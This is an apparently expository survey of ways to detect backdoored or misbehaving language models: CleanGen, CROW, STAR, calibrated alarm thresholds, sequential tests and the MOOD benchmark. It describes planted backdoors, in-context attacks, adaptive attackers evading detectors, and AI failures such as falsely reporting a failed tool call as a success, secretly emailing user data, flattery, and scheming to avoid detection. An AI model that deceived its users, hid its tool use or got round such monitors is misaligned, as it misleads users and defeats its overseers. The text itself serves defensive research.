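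| Token score | −0.4 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | −1.2 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

The ten password tokens would bring the total to at least 15. To get the running total at each token, CUSUM in effect subtracts k from every score, sums the results over each window that ends at that token, and takes the highest sum, or zero if every sum is negative. It therefore searches windows of every length while storing a single number.

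### Replacing suspicious tokens

CleanGen, a backdoor defense by Li and colleagues, compares the deployed model with a reference model during generation. It flags tokens at a likelihood ratio of 20 and replaces them one at a time, without combining their scores.

1. The deployed model writes the next four tokens.
2. The reference reads the prompt and the response so far, including those four tokens. In a single pass, it gives a probability for each of them.
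3. Going from left to right, CleanGen divides each token's probability under the deployed model by its probability under the reference.
4. If all four ratios are below 20, CleanGen keeps the tokens and returns to step 1.
5. Otherwise, it keeps the tokens before the first suspicious one and discards the rest. The reference chooses a replacement for the suspicious token, and the deployed model continues from there.

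A probability cannot exceed 1, so the ratio can reach 20 only if the reference gives the token a probability of 5% or less. CleanGen will never replace a word that the reference considers a fairly normal choice, however strongly the deployed model prefers it. (Limiting each token's ratio to 20 also still allows an enormous ratio over a whole response.)

Li and colleagues made the reference by fine-tuning a base model with the same tokenizer as the deployed model on 2,000 public examples, 200 of which were meant to teach harmless behavior. They tested CleanGen on five published backdoors. The table gives the percentage of trigger-containing prompts that produced the attacker's intended output.

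| What the backdoor does | Success without CleanGen | Success with CleanGen |
|---|---|---|
| Slants the sentiment of answers | 35% | 2% |
| Inserts a command into computer code | 45% | 0% |
| Favors a particular brand | 20% | 0% |
| Produces harmful replies in multi-turn chats | 65% | 2% |
| Produces harmful replies in single-turn chats | 77% | 3% |

Fine-tuning the deployed models on clean data worked less reliably. It removed the brand backdoor but left the multi-turn one with a success rate of 76%. Pruning a model's weights before fine-tuning worked about as well as CleanGen against the multi-turn backdoor, but lowered the model's score on a helpfulness test from 6.31 to 4.70 out of 10. CleanGen never lowered that score by more than 0.04.

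The exact threshold mattered little. At thresholds of 5, 10, 20 and 50, no attack succeeded more than 4% of the time. Most of the attacks apparently depended on tokens with ratios well above 50, which makes them easier to catch than a subtle bias would be.

CleanGen increased the time per token by a factor of 1.3 on average, and by 1.5 in the slowest case. The number of tokens per round affects this cost. If each token independently has a probability q of being suspicious, a round of k tokens moves the response forward by

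(1 − (1 − q)ᵏ) / q

tokens on average. A round takes k passes through the deployed model and one through the reference. If all passes take equally long, the slowdown is

(k + 1) × q / (1 − (1 − q)ᵏ)

With the measured q of 0.089, the formula predicts a slowdown of 2.0 for rounds of one token, 1.4 for four and 2.2 for twenty. The measured averages were 1.85, 1.30 and 1.93. Short rounds use the reference too often, and long rounds waste tokens that the deployed model has to write again.

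Li and colleagues also took three of the backdoored models and used each as the reference for the other two. Attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time, and helpfulness changed little. The comparison still worked because a backdoor that favors a brand does not make a model assign high probability to injected code. They did not test a reference with the same backdoor as the deployed model, which their method rules out. In that case both models would assign high probability to the attacker's text, and the ratio would stay near 1. This could happen by accident if both models were trained on the same poisoned public dataset.

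### Retests by other groups

Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *CROW*, proposed a rival defense and found a type of backdoor that CleanGen handled poorly. Their defense fine-tunes a backdoored model so that its internal state changes more smoothly from layer to layer. They compared it with CleanGen on ten backdoors in Llama 2. CleanGen reduced the success rate to zero for all five backdoors that steered sentiment. The other five made the model refuse a request whenever the trigger was present, and CleanGen left their success rates at 11% to 67%. CROW left 20% for one of these five and less than 3% for the other four.

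Min and colleagues don't explain the difference. A likely reason is that refusals are normal output for a chat model. If the reference gives the word "Sorry" a probability of 6% at the start of a reply, the word's ratio cannot exceed 17, and CleanGen will keep it. The reference will then also give high probabilities to the rest of the refusal. Insults and injected commands are much less normal, so their ratios can be far higher. The false backup report resembles the refusals because it consists of words that an honest assistant often uses.

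*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested CleanGen, with more favorable results. It used three backdoors that had no single giveaway word. One required two words in different parts of the prompt, one a particular sentence structure and one an emotional tone. Without a defense, they succeeded 90%, 99% and nearly 100% of the time. With CleanGen, none succeeded, and performance on clean prompts stayed about the same. A filter that looks for odd words in the prompt barely reduced the emotional backdoor's success rate. CleanGen examines only the output tokens, so it does not need to recognize the trigger.

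Liu, Li and colleagues claim this result only for their own setup, in which the operator has a trusted reference suited to the same task and can see token probabilities during generation. The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because each backdoor produced a fixed response and an attempt counted as a success only if the output was very similar to it. Replacing a few early tokens could be enough to make an attempt fail.

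Backdoors that bias a model's opinions have less predictable wording. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) studied such backdoors, assuming the attacker built the model and could poison any amount of its training data. CleanGen defended better than CROW, but they concluded that both kinds of defense either substantially reduced quality or required a lot of computation.

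### Why counting replacements can fail

Operators cannot reliably detect attacks from the share of tokens that CleanGen replaces. For most of the backdoors that Li and colleagues tested, this share was higher when the prompt contained a trigger. With the code-injection backdoor, CleanGen blocked every attack but replaced a significantly smaller share of tokens than it did for harmless prompts. An alarm based on this share would have rated the attacked responses as safer.

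Li and colleagues say that the injected command, which prints the word "pwned!", makes up only a small part of the program. The same dilution explains why the rate was not higher. The rate may also have been lower because code follows strict rules, which make it easier for both models to predict than prose. Replacing one token of the command can also keep the deployed model from writing the rest, so a successful defense leaves few of the command's tokens to count.

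Raising an alarm at the first replacement would not work either. CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens in responses to harmless prompts, few enough to preserve their quality. But even if the rate were 1% and replacements were independent, 98% of harmless 400-token responses would contain at least one. Replacing a harmless token usually just changes the wording slightly, while a false alarm interrupts a user or takes up a reviewer's time, so alarms need a much higher token threshold than replacements do.

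A short window might do better if several tokens of the command had high ratios. But if the reference can predict the rest of the command once it has begun, nearly all the evidence is in the first token, as in the false backup report, and the alarm would have to depend on how high that one ratio is. CleanGen still blocked every injected command with a threshold of 50, so a higher threshold may be possible, depending on how often harmless tokens exceed it.

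### Comparing a model with itself

CleanGen cannot detect an attack that leaves the deployed model unchanged. An attacker who controls part of the prompt, such as a company that relays users' questions to a commercial chatbot, can insert worked examples that cause the model to misbehave. In one such attack, the examples solve arithmetic problems correctly unless an odd phrase appears, in which case they multiply the answer by 2.1. A clean reference model given the same prompt would pick up the same behavior, so the ratio would stay near 1.

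Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, use the deployed model as its own reference and remove the prompt. The score for token t of the response is

sₜ = log M(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log M(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The first term is the token's log-probability given the prompt x and the response so far. The second is its log-probability given only the response so far. The reasoning is that people don't normally multiply a correct answer by 2.1 unless told to, so the step is likely with the prompt and very unlikely without it.

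STAR (State-Transition Amplification Ratio) accumulates these scores by CUSUM, with an allowance k of 2 and an alarm threshold of 8.5. It skips the first ten tokens because a model can't predict the start of a response well without the prompt. Generation already produces the probabilities with the prompt, so STAR needs only one more pass, without the prompt, after the response is complete.

Park and colleagues tested three attacks on four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using problems in arithmetic, common sense, multi-step reasoning and letter manipulation. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, the AUROC was between 0.989 and 1.000 in every case. A detector that looks for words that make a text less fluent often performed close to chance, because the malicious reasoning reads smoothly.

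Results were weaker in some other tests. For one attack on Qwen3 32B, the AUROC on letter problems was 0.75. It was also about 0.75 on both sets of arithmetic problems for Ministral 8B, which Park and colleagues used only to study the parts of their method. For Ministral, a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless responses would have caught fewer than a quarter of these attacks.

Removing parts of STAR shows how much the method of combining scores matters. For Llama 3 8B on common-sense questions, STAR caught every attack at a false positive rate of 5%, but only 0.6% when single-token scores replaced CUSUM. On letter problems, that change did not hurt performance, but including the first ten tokens reduced the AUROC from 0.9998 to 0.07 because noise at the start of each response usually made attacks score lower than harmless answers.

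Park and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the detector worked. Evading it usually made the attack less successful, but detection sometimes fell close to chance while many attacks still worked.

STAR responds to anything that the prompt makes much more likely, including most of what makes an answer relevant. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a private report, and each of two adjacent tokens in a person's name has a probability of 0.9 with the report and 0.0001 without it. Each scores 9.1 nats, or 7.1 after the allowance, so the name alone would bring the total to 14.2 and set off the alarm. The test problems are short, and their answers repeat unusual material far less than a summary would. STAR also would not score any of the false backup report, because that reply is shorter than the ten tokens STAR skips.

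### Good ranking with a poor threshold

AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but an alarm does. Park and colleagues therefore also report F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score reaches 1 only if the detector catches every attack and raises no false alarms. For an attack on Qwen3 8B that hid its trigger in the system instructions, the AUROC on arithmetic problems was 0.9997 and the F1 was 0.61. The lowest F1 in the main tests was 0.44, for the same attack on Qwen3 32B, where the AUROC was 0.98.

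These figures are compatible because the threshold of 8.5 was the same for all models and attacks. Suppose 130 harmless responses have totals between 10 and 30, and 100 attacked responses have totals between 40 and 90. Every attack ranks above every harmless response, so the AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 35 would separate them perfectly. But a threshold of 8.5 flags all 230, so the recall is 100%, the precision is 43% and the F1 is 0.61. A threshold that is too high can lower the F1 just as much, for example if it flags no harmless responses but catches only 43% of attacks.

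Detailed system instructions might cause the first of these errors, because they can also make particular wording more likely in harmless answers, which would push normal totals above a threshold that works elsewhere. Park and colleagues conclude that adjusting the threshold would solve the problem, and they point out that STAR caught every attack on Qwen3 8B in this test at a false positive rate of 1%. But this calculation uses the harmless test responses to set the threshold, and an operator has to set it before the attack happens.

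Detectors that don't use probability ratios can also have this problem. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) studies monitors that read a model's internal activity. It cites tests on AI agents in which detectors that ranked cases well did not necessarily give a usable first alert when few false alarms were allowed.

### Setting the threshold from harmless responses

To set a threshold that few harmless responses exceed, the operator records the highest value that each response in a harmless sample reaches, such as its highest CUSUM total, and picks a threshold above most of these values. This accounts for the search over windows, because each recorded value is the maximum over the windows searched. The method doesn't assume that tokens are independent, but the sample has to resemble the responses that the monitor will score in use.

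Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, an ICML workshop paper, tested two versions of this procedure. The first, conformal risk control, keeps the false positive rate within a limit on average. If f of n harmless responses exceed the threshold, the operator needs

(f + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

With a limit of 1%, up to nine of 999 harmless responses may exceed the threshold. With 99 responses, none may exceed it, and with fewer than 99, no threshold satisfies the rule.

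That guarantee holds on average over all the samples of responses the operator might have collected, so an unlucky sample can still give a threshold that is too low. The second version limits how often this happens. For example, an operator who wants 95% confidence that the false positive rate is no more than 1% needs at least 299 harmless responses, even if none of them exceed the threshold. This is because a monitor with a 1% false positive rate would raise no false alarms on 299 harmless responses just under 5% of the time. Schirmer and colleagues use a slightly different formula for the bound, but it also requires more data and a more cautious threshold.

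The rival method was a sequential test called e-valuator. Sequential tests are designed to limit false alarms when evidence is checked repeatedly as it arrives. A monitor that made 20 independent checks, each with a 5% false positive rate, would raise at least one false alarm 64% of the time. A sequential test instead multiplies likelihood ratios as the response grows and raises an alarm only if the product reaches 1/α. If the response is harmless and the ratios are correct, the chance of an alarm is at most α, no matter how long the response is. For α = 1%, the product has to reach 100, which is a log-likelihood ratio of 4.6 nats.

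The running total of log B − log G would be such a test if the harmless text came from G. But the deployed model wrote that text, so the operator still has to set the threshold from data. Unlike CUSUM, a sequential test never resets its total. If a long harmless opening brings the total down to −20 nats, a bad passage has to make up those 20 nats before it can raise an alarm. CUSUM reacts sooner, but it will raise a false alarm if harmless text goes on long enough.

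Schirmer and colleagues compared the methods on solutions to mathematics problems by Claude Haiku 4.5 and a weaker model, Mistral 7B. A third model, the verifier, estimated after each step whether the solution was correct. The simple threshold was competitive with e-valuator. The sequential tests caught more wrong solutions but much later than the simple threshold, which typically raised alarms about halfway through a solution. One version of e-valuator exceeded its false positive limit on Mistral's solutions when the limit was 5% or 10%. The guarantee holds only if the likelihood ratios are correct, but e-valuator has to estimate them from data.

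The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of test. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful responses in one collection, where the verifier was trained to spot harm token by token. They caught less than 80% in another, where they used a general safety classifier.

Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the verifier for Mistral's solutions with the lowest log-probability that Mistral gave to any token in each step. At a false positive rate of about 30%, recall fell from over 90% to around 50%. This signal needs no extra computation, but flagging responses at random would give 30% recall at the same false positive rate. The test used one model's probabilities without a reference, so it doesn't show how well a log-ratio would work. The method for setting the threshold would also work with a log-ratio, because it accepts any score.

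Sequential tests have a clearer advantage when the operator wants to know whether a model has changed, rather than whether one response is bad. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, gave the same prompts to an original model and a possibly altered one and scored the toxicity of both replies. Their test works like a series of bets that the two models differ. It starts with one unit of money and uses the results from earlier prompts to decide how to bet on later ones. If the models behave alike, no strategy can be expected to win money, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%.

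Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each along the way. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and needed fewer prompts for larger changes. False positive rates stayed below 5%. The operator can set a tolerance so that small changes don't trigger the test. The test needs only the text of the replies, but it requires hundreds of prompts, so it cannot stop a single bad response.

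### Access and running costs

The deployed-versus-reference score requires the deployed model's token probabilities, which commercial services often hide. Park and colleagues expect that mainly providers will be able to use STAR on closed models. Some services reveal the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, which might be enough for a partial version of the score. CleanGen must also stop the deployed model, replace a token and resume generation.

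CleanGen's reference must use the same tokenizer as the deployed model, which usually limits the choice to models from the same family. Using the deployed model as its own reference avoids this restriction. A monitor might also compare models with different tokenizers by summing log-probabilities over longer stretches of text, such as whole lines, that end where both tokenizers have a token boundary. None of the detectors described here does this, and the longer stretches would make a bad passage harder to locate.

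Every method also needs at least one more pass through a model.

| Method | Model that supplies the comparison or score | When it acts | Measured running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanGen | Separate reference with the same tokenizer | During generation | 1.3 times the usual time per token |
| STAR | Deployed model without the prompt | After generation | Less than 0.5 seconds per response |
| Calibrated threshold | Any verifier | After each step | One verifier pass per step |

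STAR's single pass over the finished response is fast, but the operator must either hold back the whole response until the check finishes or show it to the user unchecked. Checking a few tokens at a time lets the user see the response as the model writes it, but requires more passes. A separate reference model also takes memory for as long as the service runs.

This overhead recurs with every query. Fine-tuning a model with CROW took Min and colleagues less than four minutes and added no overhead to later responses. They regard the two approaches as complementary, since CleanGen also works when the operator cannot modify the deployed model.

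## Unusual versus harmful conversations

Backdoors suit a controlled test because the researcher knows what the attacker planted. Operators must also worry about unforeseen failures, and a classifier trained on known kinds of harm may not recognize a new one. A possible remedy is to flag whatever looks unlike the training data, in the hope that new failures will look unusual. Feng and colleagues tested this in May 2026 with a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

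### Failures that are new to the monitor

Existing safety classifiers were trained on vast collections of harmful examples. To test one on unfamiliar failures, a researcher would have to discover several new kinds, and developers would probably train the next generation of classifiers on them. Feng and colleagues instead built their own monitors from pretrained models and a deliberately narrow training set that omits certain known failures, so those failures are new to the monitors.

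The training set has 85,164 conversations, each labeled safe or unsafe. The prompts come from an existing collection. A language model answered them with a specified degree of harmful intent, and a second model judged how harmful the answers were. The monitors could also train on 533,620 ordinary instruction-following examples. Seven test sets contain the failures missing from the training set.

| Failure | What the assistant does | Conversations |
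|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request that the user has disguised, for example in code | 583 |
| False tool reports | Pretends that a missing function exists or that a failed call succeeded | 1,458 |
| Hidden tool use | Secretly calls a function, for example to email the user's data to someone | 1,488 |
| Insecure code | Writes a program with a security hole | 1,998 |
| Scheming | Plans harm in its private reasoning and tries to avoid detection | 1,006 |
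| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user and puts agreement before truth | 2,203 |
| Controlling | Subtly steers the user into harmful behavior | 1,499 |

In the first four sets, the prompts are unlike those in the training data. The other three combine familiar prompts with unfamiliar replies.

The pretraining data may well have included descriptions of all these failures from the web. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little, because models learn which behavior is acceptable mostly after pretraining. They also had a language model search samples of the labeled training conversations for each failure. For five of the failures, it found matches in at most 1.4% of the sampled conversations. The figure was 2.9% for jailbreaks and 7.8% for controlling behavior. They attribute most matches to mistakes by the searching model. However, their classifier also recognizes controlling behavior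 best, so that failure may be less new than the others.

### A classifier and two novelty detectors

The basic monitor is a guard model, a classifier that estimates the probability that a conversation is unsafe. Feng and colleagues made theirs by fine-tuning a pretrained model on the labeled conversations. They then added detectors that measure how unfamiliar a conversation is.

The perplexity detector is a language model fine-tuned to predict safe conversations, including the user's messages. Perplexity measures how much a text x of T tokens surprises the model on average:

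perplexity = exp(−log p(x) / T)

A perplexity of 5 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. High perplexity indicates that a conversation is unfamiliar to the model.

The Mahalanobis detector uses activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it reads. Feng and colleagues recorded the guard model's final-layer activations at the last token of each safe training conversation. They then fitted a multidimensional bell curve to these lists, with mean μ and covariance Σ. For a new conversation with activations z, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

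D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

D² measures distance relative to normal variation. If two independent features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a deviation of 5 adds 0.25 to D² in the first feature and 25 in the second. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) points out that D² is a negative log-likelihood under the bell curve, apart from a constant and a factor of two. Both detectors therefore rely on a likelihood without comparing it with one from a reference model.

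The combined monitor adds the scores:

combined score = guard score + λ × novelty score

The weight λ is the largest one that does not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so the tuning does not use the held-out failures. The alarm threshold allows the usual 1% false-positive rate on familiar safe conversations.

### What the detectors add

The table gives the recall of monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters.

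| Test set | Guard | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False tool reports | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
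| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average (all eight sets) | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven new failures | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The published average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, so it overstates how well the monitors recognize new failures. With or without those conversations, the average improves by seven or eight percentage points with both detectors. Almost all of the improvement comes from four of the seven failures.

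Adding a detector raises average recall about as much as doubling the permitted false alarms on familiar traffic. With a false positive rate of 2% instead of 1%, the guard model alone has an average recall of 44.1%. Adding both detectors can also help more than using a larger model. With both, a monitor based on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 averaged 36.7%, while a guard model based on the 32-billion-parameter version averaged 36.0%. The gain from perplexity was inconsistent, however, and was only 0.2 percentage points for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit that model.

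Much of the Mahalanobis detector's success comes from the guard model's safety training. When the detector used activations from the original pretrained model instead, average recall was between 39.3% and 40.0%, barely above the guard model's own 38.8%. A guard model learns to represent differences that matter for safety, so distance in its activations reflects those differences as well as novelty.

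Training on other kinds of failure helped more than either detector. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six of the seven failures and tested them on the remaining one. Recall rose from 37.1% to 81.6% for scheming and from 0.6% to 30.7% for false tool reports. Average recall across the seven failures was 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both detectors. Part of the gain comes from similarities between the test sets, two of which involve deception about tools. For sycophancy, training one model on all six other failures worked no better than combining the alarms of models trained on one failure each. Feng and colleagues therefore warn against relying on varied training data alone.

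Labeled examples also helped in later experiments on six other models. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026) compares detectors fitted only to safe data with a simple classifier trained with unsafe examples. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC ranged from 0.756 to 0.914, while the classifier's ranged from 0.972 to 0.993. The paper's own method compares each input with clusters of similar safe inputs, using a small subset of the model's internal features. One version reached 0.937 on Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.913 for Mahalanobis distance. No detector fitted only to safe data matched the classifier on any of the six models.

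### Why lies and insecure code escape

Feng and colleagues examined perplexity token by token to see why it helped detect sycophancy but not deception about tools. A sycophantic reply is full of flattering words, many of which are improbable under a model tuned on ordinary safe replies. In a deceptive conversation about tools, only a few tokens may be unusual, and averaging over the whole conversation dilutes their effect. In one of their examples, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a function that calculates mortgage payments, but this absurd call produced few high-perplexity tokens.

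Dilution is probably only part of the explanation. In another conversation, a function that should create a music playlist returns an error, but the assistant replies "Great news!" and confirms the playlist and its songs. Much of the reply repeats names that the user has just given, which a language model predicts easily. The opening may be predictable too. If every function call in the training conversations succeeds, tuning on them could make good news more probable after any call. Scoring a short window would remove the dilution, but it would not help if no part of the reply is surprising.

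The insecure programs pose a similar problem. In one, the assistant inserts text from a web request directly into a database command, which lets an attacker add commands. Programmers often make this mistake, so a model trained on their code is unlikely to assign it a low probability. Code is also generally more predictable than conversation, which lowers the perplexity of the whole text. Adding perplexity raises the alarm threshold for every conversation, so those with low novelty scores can become harder to detect. This may be why recall on hidden tool use fell from 2.8% to 0.1%.

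For the Mahalanobis detector, Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of their largest Qwen guard model in two dimensions. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations lay near this line, while insecure code and deception about tools lay far from it. The detector gave the largest relative improvements on the distant sets, but recall there started near zero. On insecure code, it rose from zero to 3.2%. In percentage points, recall rose far more on jailbreaks, from 32.0% to 54.2%. A conversation can evidently lie far from the line without exceeding the alarm threshold.

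Some failures are hard to recognize because they depend on how the reply relates to something else. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng et al., 2026) calls these failures relational. Sycophancy depends on what the user believes, and prompt injection depends on an instruction hidden in the data. The paper tested Jev, a commercial classifier that answers questions about a conversation with probabilities, on 44 benchmarks. Adding context that would be available to a deployed monitor improved detection on only one of seven benchmarks. Information that defined the failure helped much more. In a privacy test, adding a list of the secrets the assistant should protect raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.95.

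The error message that shows the playlist report is false is already in the conversation. The perplexity and Mahalanobis detectors received this message but were not trained to compare it with the reply. Asking directly whether the reply contradicts the error might work better. With one general question per benchmark, Jev had a median AUROC of 0.886, but this figure does not show how many failures Jev would catch at a 1% false positive rate.

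### False alarms on harmless novelty

A novelty detector should also react to harmless conversations that are unlike its training data. Feng and colleagues measured this with their 500 harmless Swahili conversations, without changing any monitor's threshold.

| Monitor | Average recall | Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard with perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
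| Guard with Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard with both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

A classifier that rated all Swahili text safe would also get a perfect score, so the guard model's result does not necessarily mean that it understands Swahili. The benchmark has no harmful Swahili test set that would reveal the difference.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge the false alarms but argue that developers can check harmless anomalies and add them to the training data. The last row of the table supports this, and the mathematics of the bell curve helps to explain why so few examples are enough. Suppose a developer adds n similar conversations to N existing ones, and they lie at a squared distance D² from the mean. The additions widen the curve in their direction, which reduces the squared distance to about

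D² / (1 + (n/N) × D²)

For example, with N = 40,000 familiar conversations and an initial squared distance of D² = 10,000, adding 20 new conversations reduces the squared distance to about 1,700. Familiar conversations vary so little in that direction that even a few new ones greatly increase the estimated spread.

The same calculation suggests that the detector would also become less sensitive to harmful conversations in Swahili, because they would share much of this displacement. Average recall stayed at 44.8% after the change, but that figure does not cover harmful conversations in Swahili.

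The argument also works better for large, recurring groups than for one-off oddities. A developer can collect 20 conversations in a new language, but examples of one oddity would do little to prevent false alarms on the next. Suppose 2% of a million daily conversations are harmless but unlike both the training data and each other. A detector that flagged nearly all of them would raise about 20,000 false alarms a day, on top of 9,800 from ordinary traffic. Even after correction, the false-alarm rate for Swahili is 7.6%, well above the 1% that the operator intended.

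A different measure of novelty may reduce the problem. Feng and colleagues also asked an instruction-tuned model how certain it was that a conversation was acceptable. Adding this estimate to the guard score raised average recall to 41.2%, and the combined score flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations. However, adding the estimate slightly reduced recall with the smallest Qwen model.

Ganguly and colleagues report that their detector, fitted only to safe English text, performed consistently across more than 14 languages. Its numerical representation of a Swahili conversation might be close to that of the English equivalent. But if the safe test prompts again came from their own English collection, a detector that flagged every non-English prompt would also have scored well, so the result does not show how often the detector would flag harmless Swahili.

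### Would a background model help?

Feng and colleagues use the perplexity of a single model and include no ratio between two models in their main experiments or appendices. The obvious ratio would compare the safe-tuned model with the base model it came from, which would serve as a background model. We can only infer what this would change. The table uses invented values for the average surprise per token, in nats, and subtracts the base model's surprise from the safe-tuned model's. Higher differences are more suspicious.

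| Conversation | Safe-tuned model | Base model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English chat | 1.6 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| English chat full of rare names | 2.6 | 3.0 | −0.4 |
| Harmless Swahili chat | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Secure code | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Insecure code | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| False playlist report | 1.0 | 1.4 | −0.4 |

The background model could correct for text that is generally hard or easy to predict, so a chat full of rare names would no longer look unusual and code would no longer look exceptionally safe. But the ratio would raise the scores of secure and insecure code alike, because the tuned model learns little about either from safe conversations.

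The likelihood ratio would probably not solve the Swahili problem, and could make it worse. Tuning on English conversations makes similar conversations more likely but does little for Swahili, so the ratio still marks Swahili as unfamiliar. This property let Zhang and colleagues separate newsgroup posts from film reviews almost perfectly. Cancelling the background makes novel text easier to detect, whether or not it is harmful.

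A background correction for Mahalanobis distance also improved the detection of unusual but harmless text in one experiment. In 2022, Ren and colleagues fitted a second bell curve to a broad collection of text and subtracted the distance to it, which amounts to a likelihood ratio between the two curves. For a model that summarizes BBC articles, this raised the AUROC for recognizing articles from CNN and the Daily Mail from 0.651 to 0.828. In a safety monitor, that improvement would mean more false alarms. For legal texts given to a translation model, however, the correction lowered the AUROC from 0.511 to 0.389.

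The ratio might remove some useful evidence along with the background. One of the MOOD jailbreaks hides its request in a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. Both models would assign such text a low probability, so the ratio would cancel much of the signal, as it did with deliberate misspellings in spam. Perplexity may work on jailbreaks partly because it flags this kind of text.

The ratio could have the wrong sign for the false playlist report. If tuning on safe conversations has led the model to assign high probability to success after every function call, the false report is more likely under the tuned model than under the base model, and the monitor rates it as especially normal. Correcting this would require safe conversations in which calls fail and the assistant reports the failure honestly.

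No published experiment appears to have tested a likelihood ratio between two language models on these failures. Chen and colleagues study detectors that use activations, and Guo and colleagues study direct questions. The experiment would be fairly easy to run because Feng and colleagues have released their code and data.

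## Whether a skewed reference can reveal deception

A background model can correct for whatever makes text likely or unlikely in general, but it contains no information about which departures are bad. A skewed reference does. To look for deception, an operator could take a trusted reference G, train a copy B to deceive, and flag responses with a high two-reference score, log B − log G. For this to work, four premises have to hold:

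1. Deceptive responses are likelier under B than under G.
2. The gap reflects the deception, not the style, topic or competence that B acquired in training.
3. The gap also appears for kinds of misbehavior that B's training did not include.
4. The deception leaves a trace in the text that the references read.

Most of the evidence for the first three comes from models trained to be harmful in general, not deceptive in particular.

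### Bad replies are likelier under a badly trained model

A developer can make a model misbehave broadly by training it on narrow data. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* recounts, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on code with security holes, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, measured something close to the two-reference score on such models. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations. For 60 other prompts, each with one good and one bad reply, they calculated how fine-tuning had changed the model's preference between the two. With the original model as G and a fine-tuned copy as B, their measure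 is

shift = [log B(bad|x) − log G(bad|x)] / T_bad − [log B(good|x) − log G(good|x)] / T_good

where T is the number of tokens in each reply. This is the bad reply's two-reference score per token minus the good reply's.

| | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift on 50 prompts (nats per token) | 0.448 | 0.470 | 0.412 |
| Pairs with a positive shift | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
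| Average shift on 10 further prompts | 0.290 | 0.296 | 0.290 |
| Pairs with a positive shift | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

If both replies had 100 tokens, a shift of 0.29 would put their scores 29 nats apart. This is good evidence for the first premise, with two reservations. The medical model wrote all the replies, and Haseeb and Tahir selected clear examples, so the replies may suit these models unusually well. The measure also compares two replies to the same prompt, whereas an alarm has to use one threshold for all prompts. That is harder for the same reason that successful steering does not guarantee a useful alarm.

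The choice of trusted reference matters as much as the choice of skewed reference. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* compares the probabilities that three versions of a larger Qwen model assign to a reply that begins "I wish I could kill humans who are dangerous to me." The ordinary chat version gives this reply a much lower probability than the misaligned version, which was fine-tuned on insecure code. The base model gives it about the same probability as the misaligned version, so the score would be close to zero with the base model as the trusted reference G.

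The paper concludes that fine-tuning on insecure code mostly erodes earlier safety training rather than teaching new behavior. If so, an operator might be able to use the base model as a ready-made skewed reference. But a base model differs from a chat model in everything that assistant training changed, so any reply that read more like a web page than an assistant's answer would also get a high score.

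### Preferring a reply and writing one

Haseeb and Tahir caution that their measure "does not directly estimate generated misalignment." Suppose a 100-token bad reply has a log-probability of −150 under G and −121 under B. The reply is then about four trillion times as likely under B, but B will practically never write those exact words. How often B misbehaves depends on the total probability of all the bad replies it could write.

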